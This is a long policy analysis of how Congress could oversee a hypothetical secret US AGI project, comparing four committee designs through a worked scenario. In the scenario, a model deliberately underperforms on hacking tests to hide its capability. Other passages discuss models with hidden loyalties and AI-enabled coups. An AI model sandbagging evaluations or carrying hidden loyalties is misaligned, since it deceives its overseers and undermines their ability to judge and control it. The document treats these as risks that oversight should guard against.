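The best argument for a single standing body is that its members come to know the subject and officials come to trust them. Britain provides some evidence for this. Lord Beamish was already a member when the committee published its detention report in 2018, and three other members of his committee had served in the previous Parliament. According to the annual report, agency heads often describe the committee's scrutiny as part of their "licence to operate."

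A recent case is more persuasive because it required trust from both sides. In February 2026 the House of Commons ordered the government to publish papers about Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The government wanted to protect some national security information, so the House and the government let the Intelligence and Security Committee decide what to remove. The committee approved one deletion on March 5, according to its *Press Notice* (2026). In November the Cabinet Office's senior official told Lord Beamish that more papers might need the same review (Little, 2026). The House could hardly have judged the deletions itself without seeing the secrets, and it would have had little reason to accept the government's word.

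The opposing argument is that a committee can't be an effective check if the government controls what it needs. Britain's prime minister restricted witnesses in one inquiry and delayed the report of another, and the Cabinet Office cut the committee's staff. Much of this would be harder in Washington. A president can't nominate members of a congressional committee, and Congress pays its own staff. The Senate's rules also let it release classified information over the president's objection. But when the president's party controls both chambers, its members may feel much the same pressure as British members do. Witnesses can also be hard to get under either system. The Senate's study of CIA detention relied on documents rather than new interviews.

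Control over spending is another large difference. Parliamentary governments usually have a majority that will pass their budget, and losing a major budget vote can bring a government down, so members of the governing party can't easily cut an agency's funding to make it answer a question. A congressional committee with the power to authorize spending can threaten such a cut. The foreign cases therefore probably understate how well a strong joint committee could enforce its right to information.

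The British and Canadian examples may make officials seem more willing to confide in a joint committee of Congress than they would be. British and Canadian officials know that the prime minister can remove secrets from a committee's report before anyone else reads it. That control makes the committees dependent on the prime minister, but it may also be one reason the agencies are willing to talk to them. Congress would be unlikely to give a president the same control, and without it officials might be less candid with a joint committee.

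If Congress copied only the committee, it would also leave out the other bodies that oversee intelligence in these countries. Britain has a separate commissioner who reviews the use of surveillance powers, and its National Audit Office can see secret accounts. Since 2019, Canada has had an independent agency that reviews whether intelligence work is lawful. The United States has inspectors general, a surveillance court and congressional auditors who do some of the same work, but they could oversee a new program only if the law gave them access to it.

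## Who in Congress would oversee a classified AGI project today

No classified US project to build AGI is publicly known as of early December 2026. If the government started one, no single committee would have clear responsibility for it. The agency running the project and the project's legal category would determine which members of Congress heard about it. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have been debating a new committee on AI, but most of the proposals are about regulating companies.

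### What the government is known to be building

The best-known federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page the department has since updated, Genesis combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in one system to speed up research. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects.

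That title could mislead, because an executive order had told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. The awards are fairly small. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the October round of second-phase awards at $159 million, or about $13 million for each of twelve projects. This is public funding for scientific research, not a plan to build AGI.

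Even so, members of Congress may struggle to track how research money is spent. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Civilian agencies often have to tell only the appropriations committees about such shifts, so the committees that write the department's research laws could learn of one from the press.

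The Pentagon buys much of its most advanced AI from private companies. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later fought publicly with Anthropic over using the company's models in classified settings, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The 2026 defense authorization act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials to plan for future AI, including AGI. Among the intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI Security Center. The government therefore uses AI for secret work and has begun to plan for AGI, but neither is evidence that it is secretly building AGI.

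The lack of public evidence of such a project is only moderately reassuring. A project that tried to match the leading companies would need enormous data centers and many of the same researchers, which would be hard to hide. A smaller project, or one inside an existing contract, might go unnoticed for years. Even the Manhattan Project, despite its size, stayed hidden from most members of Congress.

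### Fifteen committees with a claim

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a guide to the congressional committees that handle AI. The May 2026 version lists eight in the Senate and seven in the House. It leaves out the appropriations subcommittees, which would have to fund any government project. The table adds them and shows which committees would have the main claim to oversee an AGI project, depending on where in the government it was housed.

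| Home of the project | House authorizers | Senate authorizers | Appropriations subcommittees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, science laboratories | Science; Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Water |
| Energy Department, nuclear weapons complex | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water |
| Defense Department, outside intelligence | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense |
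| CIA or the NSA's national programs | Intelligence | Intelligence | Defense |
| Commerce Department | Science; Energy and Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Department of Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |

The two Energy Department rows matter most because some of the department's laboratories do both open science and weapons work. If the department ran an AGI project through its science office, the House Science Committee would have a strong claim to oversee it. If the department ran the same project through the weapons complex, perhaps in the same building, that claim would pass to the House Armed Services Committee.

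Other committees would have a claim because of what the project did. The Judiciary Committees would want to know if it trained on Americans' private messages, or if the government let competing companies pool their research despite antitrust law. The foreign affairs committees would have an interest in any agreement to share the system with allies. The "DX" priority rating that a federal commission recommended in 2024 would bring in Senate Banking and House Financial Services, which handle the law on defense production. House Financial Services isn't among the fifteen committees in the guide.

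Several of these committees are already claiming a role in AI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, on subjects from reporting flaws to data centers' energy use, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Two years earlier, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee held a hearing whose published title, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), makes the committee's claim plain. Even the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which can investigate but can't handle bills, held an AI hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

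New programs could strengthen some committees' claims to oversight. In July 2026 two House members introduced a bill to have the national laboratories test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the tests would look for systems that reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. If the bill became law, the committees that oversee the Energy Department would have a reason to learn about the most capable private models, even if the government later put its own AGI project in another department.

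### How the label would decide who hears

The reporting laws described earlier would send news of the same AGI project to very different people.

| How the government classed the project | Who would have to hear about it |
|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program | The defense committees, at least 30 days before it started |
| The same, with a waiver | The leaders of those committees, eight to twelve people, for the details withheld from everyone else |
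| Intelligence program | Both intelligence committees |
| Covert action of the most sensitive kind | The Gang of Eight, with a general description for the other intelligence committee members |

An AGI project in the Energy Department's science office would not fit neatly into any of these rows. That department's special access law covers the weapons complex. The Science and Energy committees could ask about the project and would review the department's budget, but they have much less experience with secret programs than Armed Services or Intelligence.

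The president couldn't just choose whichever legal category required telling the fewest people. Training an AI system in Nevada wouldn't count as covert action, but secretly using it to sabotage a foreign laboratory might. The Gang of Eight could then be told about the sabotage while the Armed Services Committees knew about the system, and each group might lack information it needed to judge the risk.

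The project's label could also change partway through. Suppose the Pentagon started it as research and later gave it to the NSA as an intelligence program. The intelligence committees would then have a right to be kept informed and could ask for the project's history, but they would have had no say in the main design choices, which officials had made years earlier.

### A project inside a private company

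The government might also pay a company to build AGI. The committees overseeing the project would then depend largely on which agency signed the contract, much as if the agency had done the work itself. The Armed Services committees and the Defense appropriators would oversee a Pentagon contract, and the intelligence committees would oversee a CIA contract.

Congress would have a harder time overseeing the project if the government paid only for the finished system. A company could train a system with its investors' money and then sell the Pentagon secret access to it. The budget would show a purchase, perhaps a modest one, but no development program. The special access law requires reports on the government's programs, so it might cover the use of the system but not how the company built it. The company could make the most important safety decisions before anyone in Congress had a right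 to a briefing.

Other committees could try to question the company directly. The chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can issue subpoenas without the minority's consent. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has sought the same power, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a subpoena doesn't give a senator's staff clearance for a secret contract, and executives would probably tell the committee to ask the Pentagon.

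A company can raise the alarm itself, as happened in the dispute over Anthropic's models. Axios reports that the public fight prompted several bills, including one each from Senators Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. Fire-alarm oversight worked in this partly secret field because the company objected to the government's terms and was willing to say so in public. A company that liked its contract would have little reason to complain, even if the project was dangerous.

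### The proposals for a new committee

The argument over a new committee began before the November election. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). After Democrats won a 56 to 44 Senate majority (The Irish Times, *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership*, 2026), the idea became part of a leadership contest.

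In a November 19 letter to both candidates for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the Senate should "consider" a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the committee to have "power and resources" and to complement existing committees. He also thought it would help Democrats become the party Americans trust on AI, an argument that could make Republicans less likely to support it. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to regulate AI quickly.

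One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, replied with a plan for a joint committee. The committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, while existing committees would get more power to oversee the industry (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts who advised Congress until Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. For a secret project, the office might be the most useful part of the plan, though its experts would need clearances and a legal right to inspect the project.

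Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader over Van Hollen by secret ballot on December 1, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer's spokesperson had told Newsweek that the senator was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs. Working through the chairs would probably leave committee jurisdictions unchanged. The chairs have good reason to prefer this approach, since a strong new committee would take bills away from them.

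On December 7 Slotkin, who had backed Van Hollen, proposed a joint committee modeled on the JCAE. Popli (2026) reported the proposal in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, along with her call to halt work on the most advanced models. In a post the same day, Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." Only the two chambers can pass laws, so she presumably meant that the committee could send them bills, as the JCAE did.

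The table shows what the three senators' descriptions specify.

| Proposal | Write bills | Control money | Investigate | See secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's joint committee | Yes | Unspecified | Yes, the industry | Unspecified |
| Van Hollen's joint committee | Would develop them; right to send them to the floor unspecified | Unspecified | Would examine AI's challenges | Unspecified |
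| Hickenlooper's select committee | Unspecified | Unspecified | Implied | Unspecified |

Luján's committee would have whatever powers the Senate put in its founding resolution. The same goes for the joint select committee proposed in the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which would focus on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Joint select committees can be powerful. In 2011 Congress created one to reduce the deficit and promised a vote in both chambers, without amendments, on any bill it proposed. Its twelve members, split evenly between the parties, never agreed on one.

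Democrats could create some of these committees more easily than others. A simple majority can add a House committee when the new House adopts its rules in January. In the Senate, Republicans could filibuster a resolution, and Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate. The two chambers could set up a joint committee without the president's approval. But the JCAE had a legal right to information from the executive branch, and giving a new committee the same right would take a law, which would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

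Some proposals start outside the committee system. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of officials and private experts, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Such a commission could study the subject quickly, but it would dissolve after making its recommendations. Congress never adopted either of the 9/11 Commission's main designs for intelligence committees. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police AI companies. Congress would need to oversee that department too.

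### Regulating an industry and watching a secret project

Nearly all these proposals are about what private companies do. A committee that oversees companies needs to write rules for the whole country, question executives and hear from people the technology affects. Overseeing a secret government project requires cleared staff, secure rooms, access to the classified budget and a right to hear about decisions before officials make them. A committee could oversee companies well without having any of these.

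The JCAE is an awkward model for regulating companies. In 1946 the government owned nearly all of the American nuclear program, so a committee could learn about almost all of it by questioning one commission. The JCAE also came to authorize all of the commission's work. Slotkin's committee would not have that power over OpenAI or Google, which don't need Congress to authorize their next model.

Jurisdiction would also be harder to define. Van Hollen pointed out that AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. If a joint committee received every bill that related primarily to AI, members would have to decide whether that included bills on AI in schools or data centers' electricity use. A classified AGI project is a much narrower subject, closer to atomic energy in 1946, so the JCAE comparison fits it better than it fits the industry Slotkin wants to oversee.

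The two jobs conflict most over openness. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, want the Senate to do its work on AI in public. They criticize Schumer for holding nine closed "AI Insight Forums," which gave technology executives access to senators while the press and public couldn't watch. The forums led to a report that stressed new funding and, in their view, included little on safeguards. They believe later AI bills failed partly because the secrecy kept voters from learning why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Many bills also fail after public hearings, so it is hard to know how much difference open forums would have made.

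Congress couldn't examine the details of a secret AGI project in public, but members could openly debate whether the government should build AGI at all, how much it should spend, what safety tests a system must pass and who may order its use. They could do so even if officials refused to confirm that a project existed. Hickok and Rotenberg note that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings on national security, an example Congress could follow in part. A committee that only received secret briefings would have little occasion to hold this debate. If the debate were left to a committee that oversaw only the AI industry, its members might not know what the government was already doing.

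## Four committee designs tested on one AGI project

The Senate proposals don't specify enough to show how a new committee would handle a secret AGI project. A worked example with a hypothetical project can fill some of the gaps. The predictions about how committees would behave are inferences from current law and the records of earlier committees.

### The project and the designs

Suppose that in 2028 the Energy Department is running a secret AGI project inside its nuclear weapons complex. Two private companies train the models at a national laboratory, and the Pentagon and the CIA plan to use them. The first computing site costs $12 billion a year, and 6,000 people have clearance to work on the project.

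Three appropriations bills pay for the project. The Energy and Water bill covers the computing sites, the Defense bill covers military and intelligence use, and the Commerce, Justice, Science bill covers safety testing by Commerce Department specialists. A different subcommittee writes each bill, even when Congress packages them together. For example, the Congressional Record (2026) for January 8 prints a House bill that contains the Commerce and Energy bills as separate divisions.

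Parts of this setting already exist. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes billions of dollars in partnerships with private organizations, though for a public science program. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that the department is well suited to AI work because it has protected nuclear secrets for decades and runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, counts about 95,000 contractors at the department's laboratories and 14,000 federal officials supervising them. At that ratio, about 5,200 of the project's 6,000 people would be contractors, so the first person to notice a problem would probably work for a company.

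The table compares four ways Congress could organize its oversight. The last two columns rest on invented numbers.

| Design | Who writes the project's law | Who provides the money | People in Congress with access | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's committees | Mainly Armed Services, with Intelligence overseeing the CIA's part | Three appropriations subcommittees in each chamber | 200 | 55% |
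| Joint committee | One 18-member committee for both chambers | The same subcommittees | 62 | 48% |
| Combined committees | One nine-member committee in each chamber | The combined committees | 58 | 48% |
| Expert panels | One 15-member panel in each chamber, with seats for members of other committees | The same subcommittees | 114 | 51% |

The figure for today's committees assumes that 15 members and five staff on each of ten panels have clearance. The joint committee has 20 staff, as the JCAE did. Each combined committee also has 20 staff, and each expert panel has 15. Under the joint committee and expert panel designs, two leaders and two staff from each of the six appropriations subcommittees have clearance.

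As a further safeguard alongside the expert panels, the Judiciary Committee in each chamber has a guaranteed right to have five members and ten staff inspect the project, but it can't block the project's decisions. Judiciary is a reasonable choice because it knows surveillance law and has no stake in the project's budget.

The leak figures use the formula given earlier, with the same one in 10,000 chance for each worker and a one in 1,000 chance for each person in Congress. The chance of a leak is 45 percent before anyone in Congress knows about the project. It would be about 46 percent if the Energy Department used a waiver to withhold details from all but a dozen committee leaders. Today's committees could therefore have the widest or the narrowest access of the four designs, depending on whether the department used the waiver.

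### Moving $4 billion in mid-year

In March the project's director wants to move $4 billion to a second computing site, because the first can't get enough electricity. The president's budget request for 2027 proposed a transfer of similar size, using $4.7 billion of unspent infrastructure money for energy and water programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. But that proposal went to Congress as part of an annual budget, and the director wants to act in the middle of a fiscal year.

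Whether the director can move the $4 billion between the two sites depends on how Congress wrote the budget. If each site has a separate authorization, a transfer can't change either one by more than 5 percent, according to the unofficial copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. Both authorizations would therefore have to be at least $80 billion. The entire defense portion of the 2026 energy and water act was $34.226 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, so the director would need a new law.

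If one authorization covers both sites, the director has far more freedom. Under the rule in PolicyRisk's copy, the Secretary of Energy must send the four defense committees a full report and wait 30 days if spending would exceed a program's authorized amount by more than 15 percent or $5 million, or if Congress has never seen the program. The wording in OSTI's *General Provisions*, from the department's 2026 budget request, would also give the Appropriations Committees 30 days' notice. Officials could therefore avoid the need for an act of Congress, and only have to report the decision, by putting both sites under one heading a year earlier.

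The table assumes that they did.

| Design | Who learns, and when | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Today's committees | Armed Services and Appropriations, 30 days before; Intelligence only if officials choose to tell it | Formally, only Congress by passing a law; in practice, any of the four committees could probably win a delay |
| Joint committee | The joint committee, while officials are still choosing a site; appropriators, 30 days before | The joint committee, if the law requires its bill to authorize new construction; appropriators, the following year |
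| Combined committees | Both committees, 30 days before or earlier | Either committee, by threatening the project's next budget |
| Expert panels | The panels, the appropriators and Judiciary, 30 days before | The panels or the appropriators, in the same ways as today |

The most useful question about the second site is whether it will have enough electricity. Poneman thinks electricity may be the biggest obstacle to AI development and cites a projection that data centers' share of American use will rise from 4 to 9 percent by 2030. Members of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would know how to check the director's plan, but under today's rules they might never see it, because the project belongs to the weapons complex. Reserving a seat for one of them on an expert panel could solve this problem.

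Combined committees would decide fastest if Congress first moved the project's money out of all three appropriations bills. If the committees controlled only the Energy Department's share, the Pentagon could pay for part of the second site from the Defense bill, and the committees would lose their main advantage.

A 30-day wait also matters more than it once did. Poneman notes that the department has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now plan new AI chips every year. The wait is about 1 percent of a six-year cycle but 8 percent of a one-year cycle.

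### Giving the CIA a copy

In June the CIA asks for the newest model. The agency wants to use it to run thousands of fake personas on a foreign country's social media before an election there, while hiding the American role.

This would be a covert action, so today's rules could split the knowledge as described earlier. The Gang of Eight would know about the operation, but only the Armed Services Committees would know, for example, that the model tended to ignore instructions in long conversations.

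Control over funding is a weak check on this decision under any of the designs. Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a second satellite costs about as much as the first. The CIA could probably run the copy within its existing budget, so no committee would receive a funding request that it could refuse. Congress would need a different rule, such as a legal duty to report before any model leaves the project.

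A joint committee could enforce such a rule if the law required both the builders and the users to report to it, as the law did for the JCAE from 1954. Its eighteen members would then know what the model could do and what the CIA wanted from it. But the intelligence committees would know more about the foreign country, and if the joint committee had exclusive rights to the test results, they could be as uninformed about the model as Symington's subcommittee once was about nuclear weapons.

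Combined committees could make the project's next budget depend on whether it obeyed the reporting rule. They couldn't cut the CIA's money in response to a violation unless Congress gave them control of the intelligence budget too.

With expert panels, a member from the intelligence committee would hear about the transfer directly, and Judiciary's investigators could check whether the invented people's posts were also reaching Americans. US law bans covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion, but posts on a foreign website can easily spread to American readers. A president would resist this design more than the others here, since up to 114 people might learn of an operation that only eight would hear about today. Before the election, Congress could restrict the details to the leaders of each panel, and it could let Judiciary read the full record of the model's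 instructions afterward.

### Training on after a failed test

In September the model fails an internal safety test. Evaluators find that it has been deliberately doing badly on hacking tests, which hides how capable it is. The director thinks that the test is flawed and that a Chinese laboratory is close behind, and orders training to continue.

Continuing costs nothing beyond the approved budget, so none of the spending notices apply. Under current law, quite possibly nobody in Congress would hear about the failed test until the next annual report, if officials mentioned it there at all.

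*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes handling such decisions inside the project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. At the time, OpenAI's threshold for new tests was a doubling, Anthropic's was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those thresholds would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

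Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a designated contact, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A civilian board of technical experts would then decide whether to resume. The board would also have to approve each model before training, after the main stage of training, before anyone inside the project used it, and before it gained access to new systems or data. At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that going ahead was safe. Approval would require a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that pauses would be likely for very advanced models, because nobody may yet know how to make a convincing case for them.

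Congress would have to pass a law to give the board this power. The board's membership is modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The safety board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

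In the scenario, such a board would constrain the director more directly than any congressional committee could. Since *INS v. Chadha*, a committee can't order an agency to stop by its own vote, whatever its jurisdiction. But the proposal sends reports to the board, executive officials, internal auditors and a team that estimates risk, and not to any congressional committee. Courts have been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials like the board's members from dismissal. If the president replaced them with people who shared the director's views, Congress might not learn why training had resumed.

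| Design | Who learns, and when | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Today's committees | Possibly nobody until an annual report or a whistleblower | Try to pass a law or restrict next year's money |
| Joint committee | The joint committee, within days, if officials obey a duty to keep it fully informed | Question the director, and send the same bill to both chambers |
| Combined committees | Both committees, within days, under the same duty | Cut the next budget, or release money in installments that depend on test results |
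| Expert panels | The panels and Judiciary, within days, under the same duty | Judiciary's experts could repeat the test; the panels and appropriators could restrict money |

Under every design, Congress would do better to decide in advance what happens when a test fails. It could forbid the project to spend money on a training run more than three days after a failure unless the board had voted to resume and the committees had seen its reasons. At $12 billion a year, the first site costs about $33 million a day, so a ten-day pause could idle roughly $330 million worth of computing if the staff found no other use for it. That is a high price for a false alarm, but it is small compared with the harm the test is meant to prevent.

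Whistleblowers would matter most under today's committees, which have no guaranteed way to hear of the failure. Existing law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger would be hard to prove for a model whose dangers experts dispute, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. For a project staffed mostly by contractors, that change might help more than another committee.

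The same problem would arise with any law on how AI is developed. A November letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. If Congress passed such a ban, someone with access to the government's own secret project would have to check that it complied.

### Friendly panels and divided chambers

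Now suppose most members of the main panel want AGI as much as the JCAE wanted reactors. With a joint committee, almost nobody else in Congress would know enough to object to the director's decision. The appropriators would see the cost of the second site but probably not the failed test. Combined committees are a little safer, because the enthusiasts would have to control two panels that can investigate separately. But within each chamber, nobody outside the committee would have the figures.

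Today's committees are more likely to include a skeptic, but most of the skeptics would hear the same briefing from the same director. Only the design with expert panels would let someone outside the main panel inspect the laboratory in person. Judiciary's investigators could then describe the failed test to the whole chamber in a closed session. They couldn't make the chamber act, and a majority that wanted AGI might ignore them.

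If different parties controlled the House and Senate, a joint committee modeled on the JCAE would be tied. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027 (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*, 2026), but a long project could easily outlast those majorities. During a tie, the $4 billion would still move once the 30-day wait ran out, and training would continue after the failed test, but construction that needed a new authorization would stop. A tie therefore favors whatever the law allows by default, which is another reason to write the default carefully.

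Combined committees led by different parties could each investigate the project, but they would also have to agree on the bill that funds it. If they couldn't, the project would probably run on stopgap funding, which usually bars new programs, so the second site might have to wait. With today's committees or the expert panels, the parties could fight over the law governing the project while the appropriators kept the project funded.

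Judiciary's access has a weakness, because the party that controls a chamber would lead both the expert panel and the Judiciary Committee. Judiciary would bring different members and staff but have the same party leaders. Congress could let the senior minority member order inspections too. Some would be partisan nuisances, but the law could limit the disruption by capping the number each year.

### How far the atomic comparison goes

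The JCAE is a reasonable model for overseeing a secret AGI project because the project would resemble the atomic program in three ways. It would have to be secret, since a rival could use a stolen AGI system, and the Energy Department's contractors are used to working under secrecy rules. It would also be technical enough that most members of Congress would need expert help to question it. And officials would believe, as they did about the hydrogen bomb, that a foreign rival might build AGI first.

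The most obvious difference from the Manhattan Project is private ownership. Poneman argues that the comparison breaks down quickly because private companies have most of the people, investment and intellectual property in AI. In the scenario, the two contractors would bring models they had already trained and might sell similar ones to the public. A joint committee could therefore see every document in the laboratory and still miss important safety decisions made outside it.

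Poneman wants Congress to write a comprehensive AI law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That is a better use of the atomic energy precedent than copying the committee, because a law can cover even companies without government contracts, while an oversight committee's power over a project comes largely from the project's need for money and permission.

AI also has far more uses than atomic energy. If agencies across the government used the project's model to review benefit claims, draft regulations and choose whose taxes to audit, a committee with exclusive power over AGI could claim authority over much of domestic policy. Congress could limit this by giving the committee jurisdiction over building the model and leaving the model's civilian uses to the committees that oversee those subjects.

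The speed of change in AI weakens the argument for long service. The JCAE took about three years to become influential, and what its members learned about reactors stayed useful for decades. New AI chips come out every year, so much of what a new AGI panel first learned could be out of date within three years. Its members would still gain a lasting understanding of how officials behave and which answers to distrust, but they would depend on recently trained staff to explain the technology.

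The most important difference for committee design is that a government could use AGI, unlike a warhead, against its political opponents at home. A capable model could search an opponent's messages for embarrassing material, forge evidence or break into a campaign's computers, and the members overseeing the project could be among its targets. In a milder precedent, the CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that agency employees had improperly gained access to a computer network that Senate staff were using to investigate the detention program. An AGI project's overseers should therefore keep their notes on systems that the project can't reach.

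### Guarding against a seizure of power

Writers on centralized AGI projects disagree about whether a government should start one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI...* (2025) compares three possible builders: large companies, national governments and a group of allies led by the United States. It warns that a national project "could be misused to undermine democracy" and argues that several democratically accountable governments would have more legitimacy, but acknowledges that the field has no consensus. An allied project would presumably give several legislatures a reason to watch it, although each might assume that another was doing so.

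Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes against centralizing because a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival and closer ties to the US government. The effect on security is less clear. Forethought points out that one project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources, but might provoke larger attacks. The essay recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges, which is roughly what congressional oversight could do.

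Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately leaves concentration of power out of scope. The proposed board would judge technical safety and stay out of strategic decisions, partly so that it wouldn't become too powerful. It could refuse to let the CIA have an unsafe model. But if the model was safe and obedient, and the president wanted to use it against a political rival, the board would have no clear reason to object, so a different body would need to oversee that decision.

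People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that obedient AI systems that could do the same work might remove that obstacle, especially if they were loyal to one leader, had hidden loyalties, or were available only to a small group. The paper recommends that legislatures as well as executives build the technical expertise to oversee advanced AI projects. It also recommends rules that stop officials from using government AI for partisan purposes and stop any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against a single centralized project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks.

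Their concerns suggest some powers that any committee design should include, though they don't choose between the designs. Overseers would need to see a tamper-resistant record of who instructed the model to do what. They would need their own experts to test it for hidden loyalties, since the project's staff might have put them there. Members of the party that doesn't hold the White House would need access that the president couldn't withdraw. A joint committee with these powers would be safer than today's committees without them.

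### How the choice depends on the fear

The rankings below are judgments, and the order of neighboring designs is often uncertain.

| Main fear | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Expert panels | Joint committee | Combined committees | Today's committees |
| Leaks | Combined committees | Joint committee | Expert panels | Today's committees |
| Delay | Combined committees | Joint committee | Expert panels | Today's committees |
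| Waste | Expert panels | Today's committees | Joint committee | Combined committees |
| Abuse of power | Expert panels | Today's committees | Combined committees | Joint committee |

The strongest argument for a joint committee is that it would know about decisions before officials had finished making them. A director who had to explain the failed test to 18 members and 20 specialists that week would find the failure hard to dismiss. A joint committee is therefore a good choice for someone who mainly fears that Congress won't understand the project, but a poor one for someone who fears abuse, because a president would have to win over or mislead only one committee.

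Combined committees seem most likely to be obeyed. They could release the first site's $12 billion in quarterly installments of $3 billion, each only after the project submitted a report that answered their questions. They could also approve the second site after one conversation in each chamber. They rank last at preventing waste because no separate appropriator would compare the project with other programs, though that ranking could be wrong if the members were determined to cut costs.

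Today's committees look worst on three of the five fears, but Congress could use them immediately. Their members and staff already understand weapons, espionage and budgets, and an employee turned away by one committee could try another. Keeping them also wouldn't require members to give up jurisdiction, a requirement that has defeated most earlier plans. With a waiver, they would rank best on leaks but even worse on ignorance.

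Leaks deserve less weight than the ranking gives them. Under the assumptions used here, cutting the project's workforce by 1,000 would reduce the risk of leaks about as much as ending access for 100 people in Congress. Overseers also don't need copies of the model, which is what a foreign government would most want to steal.

The expert panels rank first at preventing ignorance, waste and abuse because they combine specialist knowledge with separate control of the money and an outside committee's right to inspect. But they are the least tested of the four designs, and Judiciary's members might lose interest in work that gave them no power over the project. If they did, Congress would be left with two small panels that relied on the director's account of the project, and appropriators who knew little more than its cost.
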